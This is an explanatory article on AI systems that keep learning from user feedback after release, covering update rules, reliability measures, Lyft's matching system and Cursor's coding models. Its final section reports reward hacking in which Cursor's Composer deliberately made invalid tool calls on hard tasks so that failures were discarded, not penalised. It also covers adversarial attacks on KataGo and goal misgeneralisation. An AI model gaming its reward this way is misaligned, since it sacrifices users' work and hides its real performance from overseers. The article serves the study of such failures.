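# Reliability of AI systems that learn from changing feedback after deployment

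## What it means to learn from feedback that changes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well and less likely to repeat those that scored badly. For most of the field's history, engineers trained a system, such as a backgammon or Go program, and stopped its learning before putting it into use. Some systems now continue this reinforcement-based adaptation after release, because their users keep supplying feedback. Examples in *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) include what holds users' attention on recommendation services, the number of completed rides on ride-sharing platforms, and how many of a coding assistant's suggestions programmers accept.

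A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which a system chooses an action in a given situation. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, and it is a proxy, sometimes a poor one, for what the system's makers want. An action's payoff is its average reward in a given situation, so a single reward is only a sample of the payoff. For example, a programmer may reject a good suggestion because the phone rang. Payoffs can also change over time, which is called non-stationarity.

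### Updating an estimate and choosing by it

The simplest learner keeps one number for each action, an estimate V of its payoff, and corrects that number after every outcome:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward just received, and r − V is the gap between it and the expected reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gap that the learner adds to its estimate.

A hypothetical coding assistant can offer either a long completion or a short one. It receives a reward of 1 if the user accepts the completion and 0 if the user rejects it. Its learning rate is 0.2, and its current reward estimates are 0.6 for long completions and 0.5 for short ones. The assistant offers whichever type has the higher estimate, so it starts with a long one.

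- The programmer accepts: 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68.
- The programmer rejects the next long completion: 0.68 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.68) = 0.544.
- The programmer rejects another: 0.544 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.544) ≈ 0.435.

The estimate for long completions has now dropped below 0.5, so the assistant switches to short ones. This estimate is a weighted average in which the latest reward has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the first 0.128, and the starting estimate the remaining 0.512. Each reward's weight shrinks with every later update but never reaches zero. A higher learning rate makes it shrink faster, and the right rate depends on how the payoffs change over time.

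After the switch, the estimate for long completions stays at 0.435 because the assistant no longer offers any. If programmers came to like them again, the assistant could detect the change only through exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that does not have the highest estimate.

In a language model, the policy is the model itself, and there is no such table of estimates. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual loop, in which the model writes completions to a set of prompts, a separate reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights, the numerical parameters that determine the model's output. One classic rule, REINFORCE, changes the weights by α(r − b)e, where b is a reference level, such as the average reward of the batch, and e is the direction in which the weights must move to make that output more likely. An output therefore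 becomes more probable if it scores above the baseline b and less probable if it scores below it. As in the simple rule, the change depends on the gap between received and expected reward, but α now scales a step in the weights and is no longer a share of the gap. Because the same weights serve every situation, a correction learned in one can disturb behaviour in another.

### Three ways of adapting

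In live updating, feedback from users changes the weights while the system is in service. The ride-sharing company Lyft did this in 2021 to match drivers to riders. Behdin and colleagues describe Lyft's ride-matching algorithm as the first documented one to update its policy from real-time outcomes after deployment.

With periodic retraining, a model's weights stay fixed between releases. Performance declines as the world changes until it falls below a level the developers accept and they train a new version, so a graph of performance over time looks like a sawtooth. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that retraining is also adaptation. They distinguish it from live updating mostly by its trigger, since people decide when to retrain, while a live-updating system follows its own rule. Frequent retraining can come close to live updating. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400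 million requests a day, is retrained in distinct versions, but its makers need only 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a version and collect the data for the next update.

In-context adaptation changes a model's output by changing its input, without changing its weights. The input includes a record of earlier attempts and their results. For example, a language-model agent adapts this way when it reads a log of its own failed commands and then tries another tool. It is still unclear whether agents can adapt well this way over a long deployment. Behdin and colleagues leave open whether a context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, can support exploration and credit assignment (tracing a late result back to the action that caused it).

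The effect of misleading feedback depends on how the system learns. With live updating, a burst of it can change what every user receives within hours. With periodic retraining, the same feedback is stored in a log, where an engineer may catch it before the next release. With in-context learning, it affects only the session that contains it, and only until it drops out of the input.

Evidence about one way of adapting therefore does not carry over to another. An experiment in which a fixed language model reads a list of wins and losses and picks the next slot machine tests in-context adaptation. It does not measure what weight updates would do to the same model. Likewise, research on networks that gradually lose their ability to learn has little bearing on a model whose weights never change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under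 which a reliability claim has to rest on measurements of the exact configuration in use, and a change of prompt, model or tool may invalidate those measurements. By that standard, a change of learning mechanism can invalidate them too.

### Where the change comes from

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change after deployment.

A system's own actions can change the conditions it acts in. If a navigation app sends every driver down a quiet side street, the street soon becomes busy. At Lyft, each match moved a driver to another part of town, which changed which matches were possible next. A recommendation service that keeps promoting one kind of content may shift its users' tastes towards that content.

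The environment also changes for outside reasons, such as seasons, worn hardware, market shifts or new regulation. An ice-cream seller who learned in July where crowds gather will find the same spot empty in November. Some of these changes are cyclical. What the seller learned in July will be useful again the next summer, and a learner that has discarded such knowledge has to learn it again.

Goals change as well. A family that used to ask for the cheapest groceries may ask for low-salt ones after a doctor's visit. The shops and prices haven't changed, but the same basket now earns a different reward. The old records are still partly useful if someone can rescore them by the new standard, which is easy here because the salt content of last month's shopping can be looked up. Rescoring doesn't help the ice-cream seller, because the July customers in the old records have left.

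Finally, the system may face situations it has never met, like a courier who knows every street in town but finds half of them closed for a marathon. Behdin and colleagues regard such novelty as unavoidable, citing what Javed and Sutton call the Big World Hypothesis, which holds that real environments are always too rich for any agent to represent fully. The dangerous cases are rare events with very bad outcomes, which an agent may treat as impossible because none has happened yet.

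Most deployed systems face several of these at once. Behdin and colleagues judge that novelty is the main one for Cursor Tab, which often encounters unfamiliar code, and that the system's own actions are the main one for Lyft.

### Noise and real change

Noise is the variation in feedback that occurs even when payoffs stay the same, while volatility is how often or how fast the payoffs themselves change. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a slow drive to work, where the right response to the same delay depends on its cause. The driver should take the same route tomorrow if a broken-down lorry caused the delay, but another route is worth considering if new road works caused it.

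A single outcome cannot settle which it was. A run of outcomes can, because noise and change leave different patterns. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, point out that both make outcomes more variable, but that change makes successive outcomes resemble each other more, while noise makes them resemble each other less. Compare two invented records of ten rewards:

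- 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0
- 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0

Each record contains five successes. In the upper record, a reward matches the one before it four times out of nine, about what a fair coin would produce. In the lower record, it matches eight times out of nine, which looks like an action that worked and then stopped working. A learner should react strongly to new outcomes in the lower record and weakly in the upper one.

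People adjust their learning rates to volatility, but not reliably to noise. Pulcu and Browning had 70 participants choose repeatedly between two shapes that carried varying wins and losses, and varied volatility and noise independently over six blocks of sixty trials. Participants picked the better shape 71% of the time and correctly gave new outcomes more weight when volatility was high. More noise should have lowered their learning rates, but it had no consistent effect and even raised them when volatility was low. An idealised statistical model adjusted correctly to both using the same outcomes, so participants had the information they needed to do the same. When Pulcu and Browning made the model's estimates of uncertainty coarser, its behaviour came to resemble the participants', which suggests that people mistake some of the noise for change.

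The distinction is not always sharp, though. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, imagine two options. One pays out with a probability of 0.8 in every round. The other is reset at random each round, with equal odds of being certain to pay or certain not to. One can describe the second option as changing every round or as having a fixed 0.5 probability of paying, and the rewards are identical under both descriptions. Change matters to a learner only when it lasts long enough for one round's outcome to help predict the next.

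### What counts as reliable

AI agents are usually judged by their average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that this measure cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. They score agents on four other properties: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to disturbances such as a reworded instruction, predictability of failure, and safety, which they define as a limit on the harm a failure does. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

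None of those scores measures how a system performs through a lasting change in payoffs. A system that adapts is reliable if its total loss is small, it recovers quickly after a change, and it does not repeat an error once evidence against it is available.

Total loss has a standard measure, dynamic regret. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) defines it in effect as follows: in each round, take the payoff of the option that is best at that moment, subtract the payoff of the option that the system chose, and add up the differences. In symbols, with μₜ(a) for the payoff of option a in round t and aₜ for the option chosen,

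dynamic regret = Σₜ [ maxₐ μₜ(a) − μₜ(aₜ) ]

Regret can be measured as the expected sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the reward from the best option at that moment and the reward from the option the system chose. Suppose that option A gives an average reward of 0.8 per round for fifty rounds and 0.2 for the next fifty, and that option B does the reverse. A system that always chooses A collects 50 on average, the same as the best single fixed choice, so it has lost nothing by that comparison. Always taking the better option would have collected 80. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) warn in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that a system can do well against the best fixed choice with no guarantee of doing well against the best changing sequence of choices.

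Even the best possible learner can have regret above zero, so zero is not a sensible target. Besbes and colleagues proved that if payoffs can change by a fixed total amount over T decisions, every policy's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), whereas known methods keep it to about √T when payoffs don't change. Regret per decision still shrinks over time, unless the total change in payoffs grows in proportion to T. In the coin example of Liu and colleagues, a comparator that knows each toss in advance earns 0.9 a round and the best possible learner earns 0.8, so even that learner's regret grows by 0.1 every round. Dynamic regret is therefore useful for ranking systems in the same environment, but it is a poor absolute measure of how well a system performs.

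Recovery time is the number of decisions between a change and the system's return to choosing the best option. The third measure counts errors the system repeats after it has received enough evidence of the change. Psychologists call this perseveration when the repeated action is one that used to succeed. How much evidence is enough depends on how noisy the feedback is. If an action used to succeed 80% of the time and may now succeed 20% of the time, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.008 at the old rate and 0.512 at the new one, which makes them 64 times as likely at the new rate. An evaluator might reasonably start counting repeated errors after three such failures, and should set the threshold before looking at the results.

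An invented help desk shows why the average is not enough. An assistant handles twenty tickets about the same login fault and can choose from four fixes. Fix A works on the first ten tickets, after which a software update permanently stops it from working. Fix B works only after the update, and C and D never work. There is no noise, so one failure is enough to show that a fix does not currently work. The steady system uses A for the first fourteen tickets and B for the last six. The probing system tries B, C and D once each during the first ten tickets and uses A for the other seven. It uses A again on ticket 11, then B for the rest.

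| | Steady system | Probing system |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets solved | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Dynamic regret | 4 | 4 |
| Failures after the update before B is in use | 4 | 1 |
| Repeats of A after its first failure | 3 | 0 |

Over these twenty tickets, the two systems earn the same average reward. Longer calm stretches would favour the steady system, which loses no reward to probes while payoffs hold, and more frequent updates would favour the probing one. But the steady system's four failures come in a row, all from the same useless fix. Behdin and colleagues caution that average reward makes sense as a measure only where a system can always return to an earlier state, and that real deployments include irreversible failures and users who leave for good. If tickets 11 to 14 all came from one customer, that customer may leave before the system tries fix B.

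## Deciding whether a system should keep learning after release

A team that releases a learning system can keep its policy fixed between occasional retrainings or let it keep updating from live feedback. A fixed policy is easier to test because users get the same version that passed the tests, but it falls behind between retrainings. Continued learning can keep the policy up to date, but the team can't test in advance the versions that future feedback will produce.

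### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues argue that a large class of deployed systems should never stop learning. They use a definition from Abel and colleagues (2023), under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning.

1. The world exceeds the system's capacity, as the Big World Hypothesis holds, or finding the ideal policy would take more time, data or computing power than anyone has.
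2. So whichever policy the system settles on, it will later meet situations in which another policy would do better.
3. A reward remains observable after release, and it shows how well the system is doing in those situations.
4. A system that uses this reward to improve its policy will therefore outperform one that has stopped learning, and the best system never stops.

Behdin and colleagues call a case "measurable deployment" if it meets the first and third conditions. A checkers program falls outside this category because researchers solved checkers in 2007, and further learning cannot improve a program that already plays perfectly.

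Behdin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulated pendulum that an agent has to swing up and keep upright. Friction in the joint grows over time, so pushes that used to be strong enough no longer raise the rod. One agent kept learning through a single run of 250,000 steps, while another used frozen copies of the first agent's policy, taken every 30,000 steps. The frozen copies eventually did as well as the learner when friction stayed constant, but fell behind when it grew. The same trend appeared across 30 runs, although the researchers note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. The simulation also favours the learner, since its reward is always accurate and a failed swing does no lasting damage.

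The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the best possible learner. A team has to choose between a fixed policy and the learner it can actually build, which may lose more through noise and exploration than it gains by adapting. A fixed policy can also be good enough for years without being ideal. The premises support the claim that there is something left to learn, but they don't show whether the gains from learning it after release would outweigh the losses.

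### How fixed policies fail in new situations

The second step has good experimental support. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

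The reward was correct throughout training, but running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, and running right seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. A test of the agent's skill at dodging obstacles would not have revealed the problem.

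Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variety reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why a little variety in training can matter so much. Suppose that each level gives a reward between 0 and 1, and that a share α of training levels distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α in reward per level on average, or 0.001 if one level in a thousand distinguishes the goals. Real training stops within a small margin ε of the best possible average reward, so if α is no larger than ε, training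 can end with the wrong goal in place.

One remedy is to let an adversary pick the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In experiments, this made the failure less common but did not eliminate it. Designers must also be able to generate levels that reveal the failure and score them correctly, which may be hard for situations no one has thought of.

How often the coin moves also matters after release. If it moves in most levels, the reward of a CoinRun agent that keeps learning will fall sharply, creating strong pressure for its behavior to change. If it moves in one level out of a thousand, the average reward hardly changes, and live learning may leave the wrong goal in place just as training did. For live learning to correct the goal, the reward must also still depend on the coin. If the designer measured success by levels finished, the reward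 would not fall at all.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent learned the right goal by continuing to learn in the changed levels without any information about reward. This suggests that Behdin and colleagues overstate the point in writing that there is nothing to learn from when reward is absent entirely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each, and notes how little researchers know about how successive stages of training shape an agent's final behaviour. A system that never stops learning keeps adding such stages, which may make its behaviour in a new situation harder to predict.

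KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows what can happen when developers find such a failure and retrain. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

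The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games. Deeper search helped only partly. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions of this kind. This worked against the original adversary, but the adversary started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested adversaries against later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

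| KataGo version | Adversary | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Ring attack after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| End of 2023 | Ring attack after still more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| End of 2023 | New attack in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
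| May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

Not all the rows are comparable, because adversaries win less often when KataGo searches more. Still, each defence left a weakness that a new adversary could find.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, training an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier adversary, but a freshly trained one won 81% of games against it when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. However, attackers needed more computing power to beat the defended programs than the original, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

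KataGo kept training throughout this period, so the problem was not that training stopped too early. Self-play rarely produced the dangerous positions, and when the developers added them, KataGo learned to handle those examples but not close variants. Continued learning helps only if the training data includes new situations and the system can apply what it learns to similar ones. These win rates come from opponents that searched for weaknesses, so they are weak evidence of how KataGo would do against ordinary players and are more relevant to a product that hostile users can probe.

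### Objections to continual learning's advocates

Behdin and colleagues answer five objections, one of which is that periodic retraining already counts as adaptation. They accept this, but reply that a schedule set by people limits the system to what those people know. They expect this limit to matter most in areas that humans understand poorly, such as exploring other planets.

Another objection is that broad enough training will prepare a policy for whatever it meets. Behdin and colleagues reply that such training gives a system a head start but prepares it only for the kinds of change included in the training. The game experiments support both sides. In CoinRun, where the researchers knew what to vary, a little variety helped a lot. In Go, the defenders kept meeting variants they had not included.

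Some critics say that many deployments don't need continual learning. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to measurable deployment, and add that a task can look more stable than it is. For example, an industrial robot arm that repeats one movement gradually wears out and loses accuracy. The arm needs correction, but if the wear takes a year to matter, an engineer can recalibrate it every few months.

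The objection about reward is harder to answer because feedback may be rare, late or missing after release. A robot vacuum cleaner may be surrounded by instruments in the factory but get only occasional feedback in a home, and a failing sensor can corrupt what it learns. Behdin and colleagues concede this and limit their position to cases where a trustworthy reward exists. Their examples of reliable feedback are click-through rates, revenue and the share of accepted suggestions. A company can count clicks reliably, but more clicks may not mean that users are better served, and a system that learns continually from a poor proxy will follow it further than a fixed policy would.

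The last objection is that fixed policies are safer because engineers can test them thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy becomes unsafe as conditions change, or else needs human intervention, which has its own risks. They are right that test results can go out of date, but this shows only that fixed policies carry risks, not that live learners carry fewer. They themselves advise monitoring a live learner constantly and keeping a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves.

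The argument for letting a system keep learning after release is convincing when conditions change faster than a team can retrain it, feedback arrives quickly and reflects the system's purpose, and a single bad decision is easy to undo. It is much weaker when the harm from a bad update appears late or can't be reversed.

### Lyft's matching system

Ride matching is close to the favourable case for continued learning because demand changes by the hour, a completed ride gives prompt feedback, and one poor match usually costs someone only a few minutes. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft rebuilt its matching algorithm after the COVID-19 pandemic upset the usual balance of drivers and riders.

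Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting riders and available drivers, scores each possible pair, and chooses the set of matches with the highest total score. Sending the nearest driver is not always best, because it ignores where the ride will leave that driver. The new system learns a value V(s) for each driver state s, which includes place and time, equal to what an available driver in that state can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of that state is the average, $225.

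After each match, the system corrects the value of the driver's starting state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is the state in which the ride ends, d is the length of the ride, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later earnings count for less. The rule is like the one for the coding assistant, but the result now includes the value of the place where the driver ends up. Suppose a driver leaves Oakland, valued at $225, on a $45 ride to a place valued at $200. Ignoring the discount, the ride was worth $245, which is $20 more than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of Oakland rises to $227. If a driver waits somewhere without getting a ride, the value of that state falls slightly.

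These values also determine the scores for the next round of matches, so the system learns from the results of its current policy. In Miami, the estimated values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to about the previous week's level a few days later. Azagirre and colleagues built the estimates from weighted sums of simple factors, such as map zones and times of day, because they considered deep neural networks too opaque for such a critical system.

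Testing the system was the hardest part of the project. Lyft ran switchback experiments, which turn the new algorithm on and off for everyone in a region at once. The usual A/B test, which gives some users the new version and the rest the old one, would have misled Lyft because both groups share the same drivers. If the new algorithm spread drivers more evenly over a city, riders in the old group would benefit too. In a simplified version of the switchback design, a randomly chosen algorithm runs for one hour and the other runs for the next. The order is reversed the following week, so each algorithm covers the same hours of the week.

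The tests ran for about a month in 2021 across all of Lyft's regions. The effects took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so periods had to be longer than four hours for an accurate measurement. The analysts also discarded data from around each switch. Longer periods meant fewer comparisons per week and a longer experiment.

Azagirre and colleagues report that the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using Lyft's internal models, they estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. All the authors worked or had worked at Lyft, including Sébastien Martin of Northwestern University, who had been a postdoctoral fellow there. No outside group has confirmed the results in the published account, although the switchback design makes the operational figures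 more credible than a simple before-and-after comparison.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from continual learning. Unlike the old system, the new one both considered where each ride would leave the driver and updated its estimates live. Earlier ride-hailing systems used similar estimates but kept them fixed for periods such as a week. Lyft's published comparison doesn't include such a system, so a forward-looking policy with weekly retraining might have achieved some of the improvement. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports gains from a reinforcement-learning dispatcher at another ride-hailing company, DiDi, of over 1.3% in drivers' total income in A/B tests and up to 5.3% in major performance measures after full launch. These figures measure different outcomes from Lyft's and don't show how much continual learning contributed either.

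Continual learning had drawbacks that aren't reflected in the results. An early version didn't account for some details of the marketplace and recommended a significant number of poor matches. Martin told Kellogg Insight, in *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), that "you give away a lot of control" with such a system. For example, if the pricing team runs an experiment while the matching algorithm is changing by itself, the team can't easily tell which of the two caused a result. Martin also worried that engineers who lose track of what an algorithm is doing will find the algorithm harder to improve.

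### Comparing the costs

Behdin and colleagues suggest that practitioners ask whether their system receives feedback after release, whether its performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. The last question requires numbers to answer, and an invented example shows which ones matter.

Suppose each change lowers a system's reward by 0.2 units per step until the system adapts. One team retrains a fixed policy every 400 steps. A change can come at any point in that cycle, so the policy is out of date for 200 steps on average and loses 200 × 0.2 = 40 units per change. Another team runs a continual learner that recovers in 50 steps, so it loses only 50 × 0.2 = 10 units per change. But the learner also loses 0.02 units per step to noise and exploration, whether or not anything has changed.

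| Time between changes | Retraining, cost per change | Continual learner, cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 40 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| 5,000 steps | 40 | 10 + 100 = 110 |

The continual learner has a lower loss than the alternative when changes come every 1,000 steps, but almost three times the loss when they come every 5,000. The two losses are equal when the number of steps between changes, N, satisfies 10 + 0.02N = 40, which gives N = 1,500. When changes come every 5,000 steps, faster recovery can't bring the continual learner's loss below the alternative's, because even with instant recovery its loss would be 100 per change, compared with 40.

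The example treats retraining as free. If each retraining costs 4 units for computing and testing, that adds 0.01 per step and moves the break-even point to 3,000 steps. Monitoring a system that keeps learning also has a cost, which would move the break-even point back. Average costs leave out rare disasters, so a team whose system could do irreversible harm should not decide by this calculation alone.

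A team can also keep the policy fixed and retrain only when a monitor detects a fall in reward. If the new version is in place 100 steps after a change, the system loses 20 units of reward per change, less than with either alternative in the table. The advantage shrinks if noisy feedback causes false alarms or delays detection, and it disappears if the change doesn't affect the monitored reward.

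The least familiar number in this calculation is the continual learner's loss while nothing is changing. A team can estimate it before release by running the learner alongside a frozen copy in a simulation with constant payoffs. In the example, a loss of 0.005 per step instead of 0.02 would make the continual learner preferable to scheduled retraining whenever changes came less than 6,000 steps apart.

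## Turning users' behaviour into a reward

Users rarely explain what they wanted, so a team that lets a system keep learning has to record what they do, such as pressing a key, deleting a line or giving a thumbs-up, and assign each action a number. The company behind the code editor Cursor has described how it does this for Cursor Tab and for Composer, a language model that carries out whole programming tasks.

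### Cursor Tab's reward

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each time, it predicts the programmer's next action and either shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key, or shows nothing. An unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer, who has to read it and dismiss it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a similar tool.

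A filter can reduce these interruptions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes one that Copilot used in 2022. A small statistical model scored each suggestion using 11 inputs, including the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's developers instead trained Tab itself not to produce suggestions that users would probably reject.

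Jain explains the reward with simplified numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is above 0 exactly when p is above 0.25. A model that maximises the reward would therefore show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which would gain 0.15 on average, and withhold one with a 10% chance, which would lose 0.15 on average. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and takes into account jumps to other places in the code where the model could suggest more.

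The developers chose the 25% threshold. If an acceptance adds g to the reward and a rejection subtracts c, showing a suggestion raises the expected reward when the chance of acceptance, p, exceeds c/(g + c). Copilot's cut-off of 15%, if its score estimated the chance of acceptance as Jain guesses, would correspond to rewards of 0.85 for an acceptance and −0.15 for a rejection. Without a penalty for rejection, the threshold falls to 0 and the model gets the most reward by suggesting something at every keystroke. User feedback can teach the model how likely people are to accept a suggestion, but it can't correct a penalty that is too large or too small for how much an interruption bothers them.

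The reward also counts every acceptance as a success. If programmers start accepting suggestions without reading them, p rises and the model learns to show more suggestions, even though they are no better than before.

### How the reward changes the model

Cursor updates Tab with a policy gradient method, which adjusts a model's weights in the direction that raises its average reward. The formula is

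∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation (the state of the programmer's code), a for the action, and R(s, a) for the reward. The policy π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s. J is the average reward, ∇ gives the direction in which a small change in the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many requests.

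For each recorded request, the training program computes the change in the weights that would have made the model's action more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward. An accepted suggestion has a reward of 0.75, which moves the weights towards repeating the action. A rejected one has a reward of −0.25, which moves them away from it a third as strongly. If the model showed nothing, the reward is 0 and the request adds nothing. The program averages the results over all requests to get the direction of the next update. This is the REINFORCE rule with a reference level of zero.

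The formula is valid only for on-policy data, meaning actions that come from the model being updated. Suppose that a model offers a certain kind of suggestion in half of the relevant requests and that users accept it 10% of the time. The average reward for these suggestions is −0.15, so training makes them rarer. After several updates, the model offers them in only 2% of those requests, but the old log still contains them in half. Further training on that log would keep penalizing suggestions the model now rarely makes, and the log would contain few examples of what the model does instead.

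Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so Cursor could update the model 12 to 16 times a day.

### What a higher accept rate means

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are Cursor's own figures, and Jain doesn't give a sample size or margin of error, or say how the company made the comparison.

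If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49. Fewer interruptions would be a real improvement, but a headline figure of 28% could easily give the impression that the model had become better at writing code.

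Accept rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to the code. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a deployment that varied the timing of suggestions. Users accepted 4.9% of 5,460 suggestions shown without delay, 15.4% of 1,225 shown after a fixed delay, and 18.6% of 1,032 shown after a delay that adapted to their behaviour. The three phases were not a randomised comparison, so other things may have changed between them, but the rise from 4.9% to 15.4% is far larger than the margin of error.

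*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) compared two coding assistants in a study with 18 participants. The more selective assistant had a higher accept rate (8.1% against 6.2%), and participants deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9). But it made about 208 suggestions per user, compared with 333 from the other assistant, so by these averages each user accepted about 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which left less to delete. These two measures therefore don't settle which assistant was more useful.

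### Composer and its two reward hacks

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, which reads files, edits them and runs commands at a user's request. Each cycle takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and updates the weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and deploys it if the results are not significantly worse.

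The main attraction is that developers don't have to simulate the user. They can reproduce a computer quite faithfully in a training environment, but simulating a person introduces errors. However, feedback from real users is noisy, so Cursor needs very large batches of data to make progress. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's product page for a later version, still describes several releases a day.

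An A/B test with Composer 1.5 gave these results, again from the company itself and without sample sizes or margins of error:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether the user accepted it, because it also reflects whether the user later regretted accepting it. The improvements are small, but they can accumulate if Cursor ships several versions a day.

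Composer's training also produced reward hacking, or earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or use a terminal. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so an invalid call never led to a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

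Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, trying earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so breaking the call to get the example discarded is better than trying whenever p is below 50%.

| Chance of success | Trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
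| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

On a hundred tasks, each with a 30% chance of success, an agent that always tries solves 30 and gets a total reward of −40. An agent that always breaks the call gets a higher reward, 0, even though it solves none of the tasks.

Broken calls can spread even though training never rewarded them. In the policy gradient formula, a discarded example leaves the weights unchanged, just as a reward of 0 does. But the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so when failed attempts make valid calls less likely on a certain kind of task, other actions must become more likely, and these can include broken calls.

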